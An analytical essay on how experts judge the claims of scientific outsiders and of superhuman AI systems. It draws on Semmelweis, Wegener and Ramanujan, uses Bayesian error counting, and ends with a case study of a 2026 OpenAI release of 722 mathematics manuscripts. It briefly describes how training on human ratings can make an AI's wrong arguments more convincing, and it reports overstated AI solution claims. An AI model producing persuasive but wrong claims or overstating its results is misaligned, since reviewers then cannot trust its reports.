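# How superhuman AI differs from historical scientific outsiders when experts judge its claims

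## How experts judged scientific outsiders, and what changes when the claimant is an AI

A scientific claim becomes accepted knowledge when people competent in its field examine it and judge it correct. The claimant, the person or system that makes the claim, usually belongs to the field. Sometimes the claimant is a scientific outsider, a person whose claim conflicts with the accepted view and who lacks standing among the people judging it. Experts have at times examined an outsider's correct claim and judged it wrong, which is a false rejection. They can also judge a wrong claim correct, which is a false acceptance. Other correct claims are lost to neglect, meaning that no qualified person ever examines or judges them.

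AI systems now make scientific claims too, some on subjects where they outperform anyone available to check them. The obvious precedent is Ignaz Semmelweis, the Vienna physician whose colleagues rejected good evidence that handwashing saved mothers' lives. Experts judging an AI system's claims could repeat that error, or they could make the opposite one and accept wrong claims because the system is so often right.

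Here, "superhuman" means better than the best available judge on the specific matter claimed. A system can be superhuman on one theorem and mediocre on the next. AI systems had reached that level in parts of mathematics by late 2026, as OpenAI's October release of new proofs showed. Elsewhere, their level varies from task to task and is often hard to establish, because that would take a better judge than the field has.

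### Three outsiders and what their judges had to go on

In 1847 Semmelweis was the assistant, roughly the chief resident, in the first of two maternity clinics at the Vienna General Hospital. The first clinic was staffed by physicians and medical students, who also performed autopsies, and the second by midwives. Far more women died of childbed fever in the first. Semmelweis concluded that the doctors' hands were carrying decaying matter from the corpses, and from late May he made them wash in a chlorine solution. *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) reports that the death rate fell from above 7 per cent in 1840–1846 to 1.27 per cent in 1848, and that deaths from the fever fell from at least 238 a year to 45.

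The evidence that first reached the judges was much weaker. In December 1847 a supporter, Ferdinand von Hebra, published an editorial comparing a death rate of 18 per cent before chlorine washing with 2.45 per cent after it. The 18 per cent came from April and May alone. From January to March, before anyone had washed in chlorine, the rate had been between about 1 and 3.6 per cent. Large swings were normal. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) reports that the monthly rate ranged from 0.74 to 22.55 per cent in 1841. So it was not absurd for Semmelweis's chief, Johann Klein, to attribute the improvement to natural variation. A Copenhagen professor raised the same objection, and added that the trace of matter under a physician's fingernails could hardly be enough to kill.

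Lynøe and colleagues blame the rejection largely on this premature publication and on deference to eminent men. Better numbers published soon afterwards weaken the first explanation, because they did not settle the matter. Kadar and Croft found that a Strasbourg obstetrician published the 1848 figures in April 1849, and that a Paris medical journal still rejected the inference. Its editorial argued that the fall in deaths could have had some quite different cause, since epidemics come and go. Tulodziecki (2013), in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, puts more of the fault on Semmelweis, who she thinks was not the excellent reasoner that philosophers have taken him for. Kadar and Croft reply that she has misread the history of his theory.

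The evidence did contain an answer to the objection that the death rates varied naturally. The hospital assigned women to the two clinics by day of the week, which is close to random assignment, and in 1848 the clinics' death rates were almost identical. But nobody yet had the statistical methods to see why that mattered, and germ theory, which would have explained the mechanism, was still almost two decades away. Still, many clinicians adopted handwashing while rejecting the theory, and by January 1852 a journal notice, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, described Semmelweis's testimony as "overwhelming".

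Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had moved apart. Anyone could examine the evidence. As Oreskes recounts in *Continental Drift*, the coastlines fit together, and distant continents share fossils and rock formations. But geologists found the idea hard to accept because of what they would have to give up. According to The Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016), the American geologist Chamberlin quoted a colleague in 1928 as saying that to believe Wegener was to forget seventy years of learning and start over. Wegener's standing did not help. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, no German university would give him a professorship, and the one he got at Graz in 1924 was in meteorology and geophysics.

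Speakers at a 1926 symposium in New York rightly attacked the forces Wegener had suggested, the Earth's spin and the pull of the tides, and Discover's *Continental Drift* counts this among many valid objections. But *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that the symposium papers were too weak to justify rejecting every version of moving continents, and Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, denies that the missing mechanism explains the rejection at all. Geologists badly wanted a new theory at the time, and one of them had complained in 1921 of a "bankruptcy" in theories of mountain-building. The most telling fact is that American earth scientists stood united against drift while their European colleagues were more receptive, as Oreskes (1999) notes in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*. Both groups could read the same evidence, so something besides the evidence influenced their judgments.

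Srinivasa Ramanujan is the closest human parallel to an AI system. In January 1913 Ramanujan, a clerk in the accounts department of the Madras port on £20 a year, wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. In the letter, which Hardy printed in his obituary notice *Srinivasa Ramanujan* (1921), he said he had "no university education". He enclosed more than a hundred theorems, by the count of Science Musings (1987), without derivations. Ramanujan had already tried other leading mathematicians, who "could not be bothered", in the words of the psychologist Hans Eysenck, whom *The First Letter* quotes. They neglected his work without judging it, and Hardy nearly did the same. According to IMSc, an Indian mathematics institute, he glanced at the pages, took the writer for a fraud and went off to lecture and play tennis. That evening he sat down with his collaborator J. E. Littlewood to argue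 over whether a fraud of genius or an unknown mathematician of genius was less likely.

In *Ramanujan*, Hardy (1940) describes how he worked through a sample of Ramanujan's formulae. He began with the ones he recognised, including one of Laplace's and one from a 1907 paper. He thought he could prove two of the integrals, and he did, with more trouble than he had expected. Some of the series were harder than they looked, which suggested that Ramanujan had more general theorems he hadn't shown. Three continued fractions (fractions nested endlessly inside fractions) defeated him completely. He decided they must be true because nobody could have had the imagination to invent them if they were false. He also concluded that Ramanujan was honest, because great mathematicians are more common than frauds of such skill.

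His reply of 8 February, which MacTutor's *8th February* reproduces, asked for proofs and sorted the results into three classes: those already known or easy to derive from known theorems, those that were new but more curious than important, and those that seemed both new and important. Ramanujan's answer was shrewd. He asked Hardy to verify the results, and if they agreed with Hardy's own, to grant that there might be some truth in the method behind them. He also mentioned that under his theory the sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … equals −1/12, and guessed that Hardy would direct him to the lunatic asylum. (Modern theories of divergent series assign the same value.)

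The letter mixed good results with bad ones, and nothing in it showed which were which. Hardy later estimated that about two-thirds of the best work Ramanujan did in India was rediscovery. One formula in the letter was false, though it led the two men to their joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum. Much of what Ramanujan claimed about prime numbers was also false. By the definition above, the letter put him ahead of Hardy on continued fractions but well behind him on primes.

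Hardy's method relied on two conditions that an AI system's judges may lack. First, he could check a fair share of the formulae himself and trust the rest on that basis, though even this failed when the checked formulae came from one subject and the rest from another. Second, he could infer that a formula was true because nobody could have invented it. That inference worked because a convincing fake would have required enormous skill, but a language model, a program trained to produce text, can produce a formula that only looks deep as easily as one that is.

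### What the remembered cases leave out

These cases don't show how often experts misjudge outsiders. People remember Semmelweis and Wegener because they turned out to be right, and mostly forget the outsiders who were wrong, of whom there must have been many. Mistaken dissenters take advantage of this selective memory. One essay likened an author of the Great Barrington Declaration to Semmelweis. The declaration was a 2020 proposal to let the coronavirus spread among the young and healthy. Science-Based Medicine, a site run by physicians, examines the essay and treats the comparison as a habit of cranks.

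We can learn little from famous cases about how well experts judge outsiders. Suppose outsiders bring a field 1,000 claims, of which ten are correct, and the experts reject all the wrong ones and five of the right ones. They have judged 995 of the 1,000 claims correctly, but people remember the five mistakes. A field that received only twenty claims and wrongly rejected five of them would be remembered for the same number of mistakes. The two fields differ in the base rate, which is the share of a claimant's claims that are correct before anyone examines them, and in the number of claims that have been forgotten.

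Memory is selective in other ways too. Correct claims that experts reject and nobody rediscovers are forgotten, and outsiders whom experts accept quickly soon stop looking like outsiders. Even the rejections people remember are often exaggerated. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who linked a bacterium to stomach inflammation in 1983 and later to ulcers, are a stock example of dogmatic dismissal, yet Science-Based Medicine points out that they had essentially won within ten years, which is fast for medicine. The three cases show what information judges had and how they used it, but not how often experts get outsiders wrong, let alone AI systems, whose claims may be correct at a very different rate from those of amateurs writing to professors.

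### Five kinds of evidence about a claimant

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose reasonably between two experts who disagree: the arguments each side gives, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of expertise, interests and biases, and track record.

Experts judging an AI system, unlike laypeople, can compare its claims with their own opinions on the subject, which is why Goldman treats experts appraising each other as a separate case. But this test fails when the claimant knows more than the judge. Wherever the claimant is ahead, the two disagree, and the judge marks the claimant down for it. Chamberlin's colleague applied this test to Wegener. So on claims where a system really is superhuman, the expert is closer to a layperson's position and has to rely on the evidence a layperson would use.

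Scholars disagree about how much weight that evidence can bear. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that using the five kinds well already takes expertise, for example to know whether a consensus formed independently. This is a serious problem for the general public but a smaller one for specialists, who at least know how their field works. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis in philosophy, applies the list to AI systems, arguing that consensus, bias and track record bear on whether any kind of source is right. That seems correct, but the same kind of evidence can be worth much more or much less when the source is a machine.

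The outsiders mostly argued badly or late, which made their work look worse than it was. Semmelweis left it to others to publish his first results, Wegener explained continental drift by forces that could not have caused it, and an Indian journal editor sent back one of Ramanujan's early articles more than once because readers could not follow it. An AI system supplies a full argument in professional format and answers an objection within seconds. Readers use fluency, detail and a confident tone as clues to quality, but these are surface signs of correctness. Goldman allowed that quick, smooth replies might suggest mastery, but warned that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have the same polish.

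Agreement of other experts counted against Semmelweis and, in America at least, against Wegener. Ramanujan had little of it to show Hardy, and his letter mentions only that local mathematicians called his results "startling". The value of agreement depends on independence, and Goldman shows why with a little probability. Suppose expert X is three times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. X's endorsement then triples the odds that the claim is true. A second expert, Y, multiplies the odds again by

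P(Y believes it | X believes it and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it | X believes it and it is false).

If Y is as reliable as X and judges independently, this factor is also three, and the odds rise ninefold. If Y agrees with X just as often when X is wrong as when X is right, the factor is one and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The agreement of geologists who had all learned the same geology was therefore weaker evidence against Wegener than their number suggested. Agreement among AI systems is even weaker evidence. Ten runs of one model that reach the same answer may be barely stronger evidence than one run, and models from rival companies learn from overlapping text, so they probably share some mistakes.

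The outsiders had weak credentials. Semmelweis held a junior post, Wegener held a chair in a neighbouring subject, and Ramanujan had failed his college examinations. An AI system has test scores and its developer's name. The scores come from questions with known answers, whereas nobody yet knows whether a new scientific claim is correct. The developer's name gives the system standing that Ramanujan lacked as a clerk in Madras.

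When the claimant is an AI, its developer's interests also matter. Critics did accuse Wegener of bias, and one, quoted in Discover, said he was "advocating a cause". An AI system has no salary or professorship at stake, but the company announcing its discoveries has a great deal to gain, much like a drug company that pays for a study of a new drug. Goldman cites a review of studies on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those paid for by drug companies.

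Training can introduce a less familiar bias. Bell lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, among the features of AI systems with no human counterpart. Bell holds that such differences leave the comparison with human experts intact. That conclusion is premature, because if raters favour answers that convince them, training can make wrong arguments more convincing, and the first kind of evidence on Goldman's list then loses value.

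Goldman thinks a claimant's track record, meaning their earlier claims and how each turned out, may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. A claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. For example, it takes an astronomer to predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Semmelweis and Wegener each staked nearly everything on one large claim, so their judges had no series of claims to score. Ramanujan's letter contained a small track record, which he was asking Hardy to use. An AI system can build up a far longer one, with thousands of scored answers. But the record belongs to one version of the system, which its developer may soon replace, and it covers only claims that people managed to check. Those may be easier than the claims that require a superhuman system.

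Goldman's list assumes a layperson facing two experts and a single question, so it leaves out some differences between outsiders and AI systems. Ramanujan's hundred theorems were a remarkable number for one letter, but an AI system can produce claims faster than specialists can read them, which makes neglect a bigger danger than it was for most outsiders. Outsiders could also face personal consequences, as when Semmelweis lost his post in Vienna. A person who may suffer for a mistake has a reason to check before speaking, and Bell counts this exposure to consequences among the human features that AI systems lack. Judges also have attitudes to machines as such. Some follow a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias), while others give its advice less weight than its accuracy deserves (algorithm aversion). In mathematics, an AI system has the advantage that it can sometimes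 supply a formal proof, which a program can check step by step, so the judge needs far less evidence about the claimant.

### Dismissal or deference

Two opposed expectations grow out of these differences, and each has a decent case.

The first is that experts will dismiss AI findings. A superhuman claim will often contradict what the field believes or rest on methods its members have never used. Experts who judge a claimant by how far it agrees with them will mark it down, as the geologists did. The AI also has no reputation to lose and no colleagues to argue for it. Hardy had only one strange letter on his desk that day and still almost put it aside. A specialist who has read fifty worthless machine-written papers has a sensible reason to skip the next one, even though it may be correct.

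The second expectation is that experts will accept the findings with little scrutiny. The AI lacks most of the disadvantages that hurt the outsiders. It writes clearly, answers objections, has a famous company behind its result, and has been right before. Checking is slow and earns little credit, and it feels more like wasted effort as the system gets more answers right. People treat software as an instrument whose readings they can simply copy down, which nobody did with Ramanujan, and an expert who treats the AI this way may stop judging its claims at all.

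The same expert might both reject an AI claim that contradicts a settled belief and accept, without checking closely, one that fits it. Experts would then wrongly reject claims that were surprising but correct, and the errors they accepted would be those that looked ordinary.

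## How false rejections and false acceptances are counted

Four quantities determine whether experts mostly reject an AI system's correct claims or mostly accept its wrong ones: the base rate (the share of claims that are correct), the experts' ability to tell correct claims from wrong ones, the acceptance threshold (how probable a claim must seem before an expert accepts it), and the share of claims that experts examine at all. AI systems and human outsiders can be compared on the same four quantities.

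### What a favourable verdict is worth

Suppose an expert reads a claim and finds it convincing. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is correct, and the rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong, so 10 per cent becomes 1 to 9. Then

odds after review = odds before review × P(convincing | correct) ÷ P(convincing | wrong)

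P(convincing | correct) is the probability that a correct claim convinces the expert, and P(convincing | wrong) is the probability that a wrong claim does. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the expert's verdict is as evidence.

If 100 of 1,000 claims are correct, and experts judge 90 per cent of both the correct and the wrong claims rightly, they accept 90 correct claims and falsely reject 10. They also reject 810 wrong claims and falsely accept 90. Half of the 180 claims they accept are therefore wrong, even though they judged 900 of the 1,000 rightly. The likelihood ratio gives the same result, since 0.9 ÷ 0.1 is 9, which turns the initial odds of 1 to 9 that a claim is correct into even odds once experts accept it.

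Someone who rejected all 1,000 claims without reading them would also have been right 900 times. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* against scoring judges by plain accuracy when correct claims are rare.

The base rate can matter more than the quality of the judge. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a program that flags 95 per cent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. If 1 per cent of all essays come from an AI, only about 16 per cent of the flagged essays do. If half of all essays come from an AI, 95 per cent of the essays flagged by the same program do.

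The likelihood ratio depends on the test as well as on the person applying it. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) gives the example of software that uses brain activity to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at. Suppose that 95 per cent of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90 per cent of spurious ones, because the image generator makes everything look realistic. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06, and realism is almost worthless as evidence. Another test is to have a judge use the reconstruction to pick the right picture from 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions succeed 90 per cent of the time and spurious ones 1 per cent, the ratio is 90.

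Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that the reliability of expert judgment depends mostly on P(convincing | wrong), because good claims nearly always look convincing. That is roughly true in ordinary science, but less so for a superhuman AI. A proof that uses ideas its readers have never met may be correct and still fail to convince them. Experts who could follow only 60 of the 100 correct claims would reject the other 40, however good they were at spotting errors.

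### How sure an expert needs to be

Whether to accept a claim depends on more than how probable it is. The philosopher Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the evidence a scientist should demand depends on "how serious a mistake would be". We want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but we need less evidence to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

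The threshold follows from comparing expected costs. Let p be the probability that a claim is correct, C_FA the cost of a false acceptance and C_FR the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the claim is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Rejecting it is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_FR. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_FR, which is the same as p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

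If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for accepting a claim is 50 per cent. It rises to 90 per cent if a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, and falls to 20 per cent if a false rejection is four times as bad as a false acceptance. It can therefore be right to reject a claim that is probably correct. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold for computer programs that sort cases into classes, and gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

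Rudner expected the objection that scientists should only report probabilities and let others decide which hypotheses to accept. He answered that settling on a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Philosophers still argue about this, but it makes little difference to how errors are counted, because journals have to decide whether to publish a paper, and mathematicians have to decide whether to build on a theorem.

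Putting the threshold together with Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence for a claim has to be. An expert should accept when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds

(odds that a claim from this source is wrong) × C_FA ÷ C_FR

If the base rate is 10 per cent and false rejections and false acceptances are equally bad, the evidence must be at least nine times as likely to appear for a correct claim as for a wrong one. If the base rate is 50 per cent, any evidence that favours the claim is enough. An expert's standard of evidence therefore depends on an estimate of the base rate, which may be wrong.

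### Changing one quantity at a time

The table starts with the 1,000 claims above and then changes one thing in each row.

| Case | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Correct, never read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts read everything | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Experts read only 200, chosen at random | 18 | 18 | 2 | 80 |
| Experts catch only 75 per cent of wrong claims | 90 | 225 | 10 | 0 |
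| 90 per cent of the claims are correct | 810 | 10 | 90 | 0 |

Some kinds of training can make wrong claims more convincing. The experts then reject no more correct claims than before, but they accept more wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 3.6 and only 29 per cent of the claims they accept are correct. If wrong claims became as convincing as correct ones, the ratio would be 1 and 10 per cent of accepted claims would be correct, the same share as among all the claims judged.

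In the last row, false rejections become more common than false acceptances. The experts are as skilled as before, but they now judge 900 correct claims and only 100 wrong ones. They reject 90 of the correct claims and accept 10 of the wrong ones. Half of the 180 claims they reject are correct, so you learn very little from a rejection by these experts.

### Claims that nobody reads

When experts read only 200 claims, they reject two correct ones and leave another 80 correct ones unread. Only the two rejections are errors of judgment. With perfect judgment, the experts would accept those two and reject the 18 wrong claims they had accepted, but they would still miss the 80. A field with excellent judges can therefore lose most of the correct claims sent to it. If the experts instead read 400 claims with their original accuracy, they would accept another 18 correct claims and another 18 wrong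 ones.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models the share of claims that reviewers verify as the amount of checking a community can do, divided by the number of claims times the effort needed to check each one, up to a maximum of one. If the system in the example produced 10,000 claims at the same base rate and the experts still read 200, they would accept and reject as many as before but leave 980 correct claims unread.

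A shortage of checking can cause false acceptances as well as neglect. In the model of You and colleagues, a paper that no reviewer verifies still gets a score, based on superficial signals such as small benchmark gains or an air of technical depth.

Something similar happens inside a single long argument when an expert reads only part of it. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, simulated this with collections of statements from fact-checking datasets. Half of the collections were sound, and the other half contained two false or unsupported statements. A simulated checker tested five random statements from each collection and passed it if all five held up. The checker passed 22 per cent of the flawed collections with ten statements and 88 per cent of those with 80. A collection that passed had an 82 per cent chance of being sound if it was short but only 53 per cent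 if it was long, barely above the 50 per cent chance before checking. To keep that chance at 80 per cent, the checker would have to test 5 statements out of 10, or 40 out of 80. This checker never misjudged a statement it tested, so a human reader would probably do worse.

### Expectations that lag behind the system

Experts estimate how often a claimant is right from its past claims. If an AI system improves quickly, most of those claims came from older, worse versions, so the experts' estimate is too low and they demand too much evidence.

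Elkan proved how to correct a probability when the base rate changes. In odds, the correction is to divide by the old base-rate odds and multiply by the new ones. Say an expert thinks that 10 per cent of a system's claims are correct, and after reading one of them puts its probability at 40 per cent. If half of the system's claims are in fact correct, the odds should be nine times higher, and the probability is 86 per cent. With equal costs, the expert rejects a claim that is very likely correct, having weighed its evidence perfectly well. (Elkan assumes that correct and wrong claims each look the same as before and only their proportions change. A better system may also make better-looking mistakes, and then the correction is too large.)

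To illustrate the effect on the counts, suppose that the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for correct claims and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. The curves are far enough apart that a standard halfway between them classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly. Suppose also that both errors are equally bad, and that experts choose the standard that would produce the fewest errors at the base rate they expect. The results below are for 1,000 claims, all of which are read.

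| Claims that are correct | Share the experts expect | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 34 | 15 |
| 10% | 50% | 10 | 90 |
| 50% | 10% | 168 | 8 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 50% | 90 | 10 |
| 90% | 90% | 15 | 34 |

If experts still expect 10 per cent of the claims to be correct when half are, they reject 168 correct claims, more than three times as many as they should. Experts may also overrate a system that one success has made famous. If they expect half of its claims to be correct when only 10 per cent are, they accept 90 wrong claims instead of 15.

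That second case has the same numbers as the original example, so the experts in that example were too lenient if the two errors are equally bad. Their standard made sense only if they thought a false rejection was nine times as bad as a false acceptance. The table also shows that the reversal described earlier depends on experts keeping one standard. Those experts make more false rejections as the base rate rises, but experts who adjust their standard end up making mostly false acceptances, because they have good reason to trust the source.

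Experiments show that people's standards depend on the base rates they are used to. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, had 803 users of a medical image-labelling app judge whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, in blocks of 80 images. After a block with 20 per cent melanomas, in which the app marked each answer right or wrong, users were more reluctant to call a lesion cancer in the next block, even if half the lesions there were melanomas. After a block with 50 per cent melanomas and the same feedback, they were more willing to do so. Wolfe found no sign that the effect faded, even when a day or more separated the blocks.

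*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Small studies found the largest shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average. Radiologists and airport security officers did not differ reliably from novices. Checking a proof is very different from visual search, so I expect the direction of the effect to carry over to scientific claims, but not necessarily its size.

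In Wolfe's experiment, blocks without feedback had no measurable effect on the next block. Experts judging scientific claims often get no feedback, especially on claims they reject, which others may never pursue. An expert who has come to distrust a system will therefore see little that could change that opinion. An expert who accepts too many claims is more likely to discover the mistake, because other people build on those claims and some of them fail. If so, undue distrust should last longer than undue trust.

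Some evidence also suggests that expectations about AI have lagged behind its progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, in which both AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the same tendency in a separate tournament, again strongest among superforecasters.

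In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. About a year later, in November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with AI. One early success can't show that a 60 per cent forecast was wrong, and the forecast concerns what AI can do, not the share of its claims that are correct. But an expert who is a year or two behind on what AI can do probably also underestimates how often its claims are correct.

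### Rates, counts and harm

The experts in the first table accept 10 per cent of wrong claims whether the base rate is 10 or 90 per cent. They make 90 false acceptances in the first case and 10 in the second, and the share of accepted claims that are wrong falls from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. People who quote "the error rate" of a review process may mean either the share of wrong claims that are accepted or the share of accepted claims that are wrong, so it helps to ask which.

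A low error rate can still mean a large number of false acceptances. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an automated process accepted 14,274 claims about heart treatment. From an expert review of 100 of them, the paper estimates that 3.2 per cent of the accepted claims, or about 452, were wrong, with a plausible range of 95 to 963.

The error count is a poor measure of harm. None of the five errors the reviewer found was an invention. One answer gave the threshold for episodes of rapid heartbeat as 175 beats per minute, when the guideline gives 170. Another reported a Class IIa recommendation as Class I, the strongest grade. These count equally as errors, but the second could lead doctors to favour a treatment more strongly than the guideline does.

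The harm from each kind of error is the number of errors multiplied by the damage each one does. If a false rejection does twenty times the damage of a false acceptance, the 10 false rejections in the first example do more harm than the 90 false acceptances, by 200 to 90. While it goes unread, a correct claim does as little good as one that experts reject, so neglect should be counted too. But a rejection may be harder to undo, because the recorded verdict discourages later readers.

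### Which quantity each difference changes

The volume of claims affects what share of them experts examine, and polish affects how well experts can tell correct claims from wrong ones. An outsider's clumsy presentation lowers P(convincing | correct), while an AI system's fluency raises P(convincing | wrong). Formal proof lowers P(convincing | wrong), because a proof checker accepts almost no invalid proofs. It also raises the share of claims examined, because a program can check proofs that no expert has time to read. An expert still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary language.

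Reputation and track record affect the base rate of true claims that experts expect. An AI's lack of personal consequences for mistakes can lower the actual base rate. It may also raise the experts' acceptance threshold, because an expert who approves a false claim may have to answer for it if nobody else will.

Automation bias leads experts to set the threshold for accepting a claim too low, given the harm each kind of error does, and algorithm aversion leads them to set it too high. In the extreme case of automation bias, an expert accepts claims without reading them, so unexamined claims end up accepted instead of neglected.

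## Hundreds of claims at once: OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026

In an example above, experts could read only 200 of the 1,000 claims sent to them. Mathematicians faced a real case of this on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, all from one unreleased model. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says the company began training the model on 28 August. By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

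### What OpenAI published

The manuscripts fall into 372 groups, roughly one for each problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which a reader can often check faster than a general proof.

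The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at the strip's edge that narrows higher up the strip. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that no zeros lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side.

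OpenAI's staff compiled the unsolved research problems into new test sets once its models could solve school olympiad questions, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. For most problems, the model got a single prompt telling it to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open", according to the newsletter thezvi.

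OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000. A specialist's time to referee the resulting paper would often cost more.

Some of the questions puzzled mathematicians because they were so specific or so sharply contradicted what specialists believed. Several people doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suggested that the model had posed them itself, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the model did pose them, the 4,000 problems may include many that suited it, and its success rate would be a weaker measure of its ability across mathematics.

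The repository also contains formal proofs, written for the proof checker Lean. According to Infobae, they cover about 42 per cent of the main results. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University whose article ACS (2026) republished, puts the number at 300. Since 300 is about 42 per cent of 722, the percentage seems to refer to manuscripts rather than to the 372 problems. That leaves a little over 400 manuscripts with only a written argument.

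### Failures and the base rate

OpenAI disclosed more about its failures this time than it had in the summer. In August, Gary Marcus complained in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics* that the company had reported an earlier set of successes without saying which problems its system had failed to solve. In October, OpenAI reported that its model had solved 372 of 4,000 problems, or about 9 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in an earlier announcement that Leech and colleagues mention. But it did not publish the problems the model had not solved. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told *Scientific American* that it should, because "that is how open science works" (Infobae gives the remark in Spanish).

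The 9 per cent success rate does not show how often the model is right when it claims a proof, because the figures of 4,000 and 372 are compatible with two very different cases. If the model reported failure on 3,600 problems and was right about nearly all the others, its claims are extremely reliable. If it instead produced 4,000 confident proofs and OpenAI's staff or software rejected nine in ten, a mathematician who received its next proof directly should be very suspicious.

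*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper from early 2026, had shown how to report the missing step. The researchers ran an AI system on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system's own checker narrowed its answers to 212 candidates, and people graded 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a trivial or unintended reading of the question. Only 13, or 6.5 per cent, correctly answered the question Erdős had meant to ask, and for eight of those the solution was already in the literature.

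Those percentages don't carry over to OpenAI's model, which is much newer and worked on other problems, but they give a base rate for each stage. They also show a kind of error that Lean can't catch. Lean would have accepted a formal proof of any of the 50, because the reasoning was valid and only the question was wrong. On 10 October, four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

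The eight solutions already in the literature had a precedent. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of these problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. Many mathematicians would have remembered this a year later, when OpenAI announced several hundred solutions at once.

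### The first days

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. The company revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Leech and colleagues call such repairs normal in research mathematics. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts. The difference matters a little, because finding the error within a day would mean that outsiders were reading closely.

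The withdrawals also show that the 722 manuscripts are not all independent of each other. One wrong sign led to the withdrawal of three papers. The release also includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new papers in the release. If each of the three papers independently had a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that the whole argument holds would be about 86 per cent.

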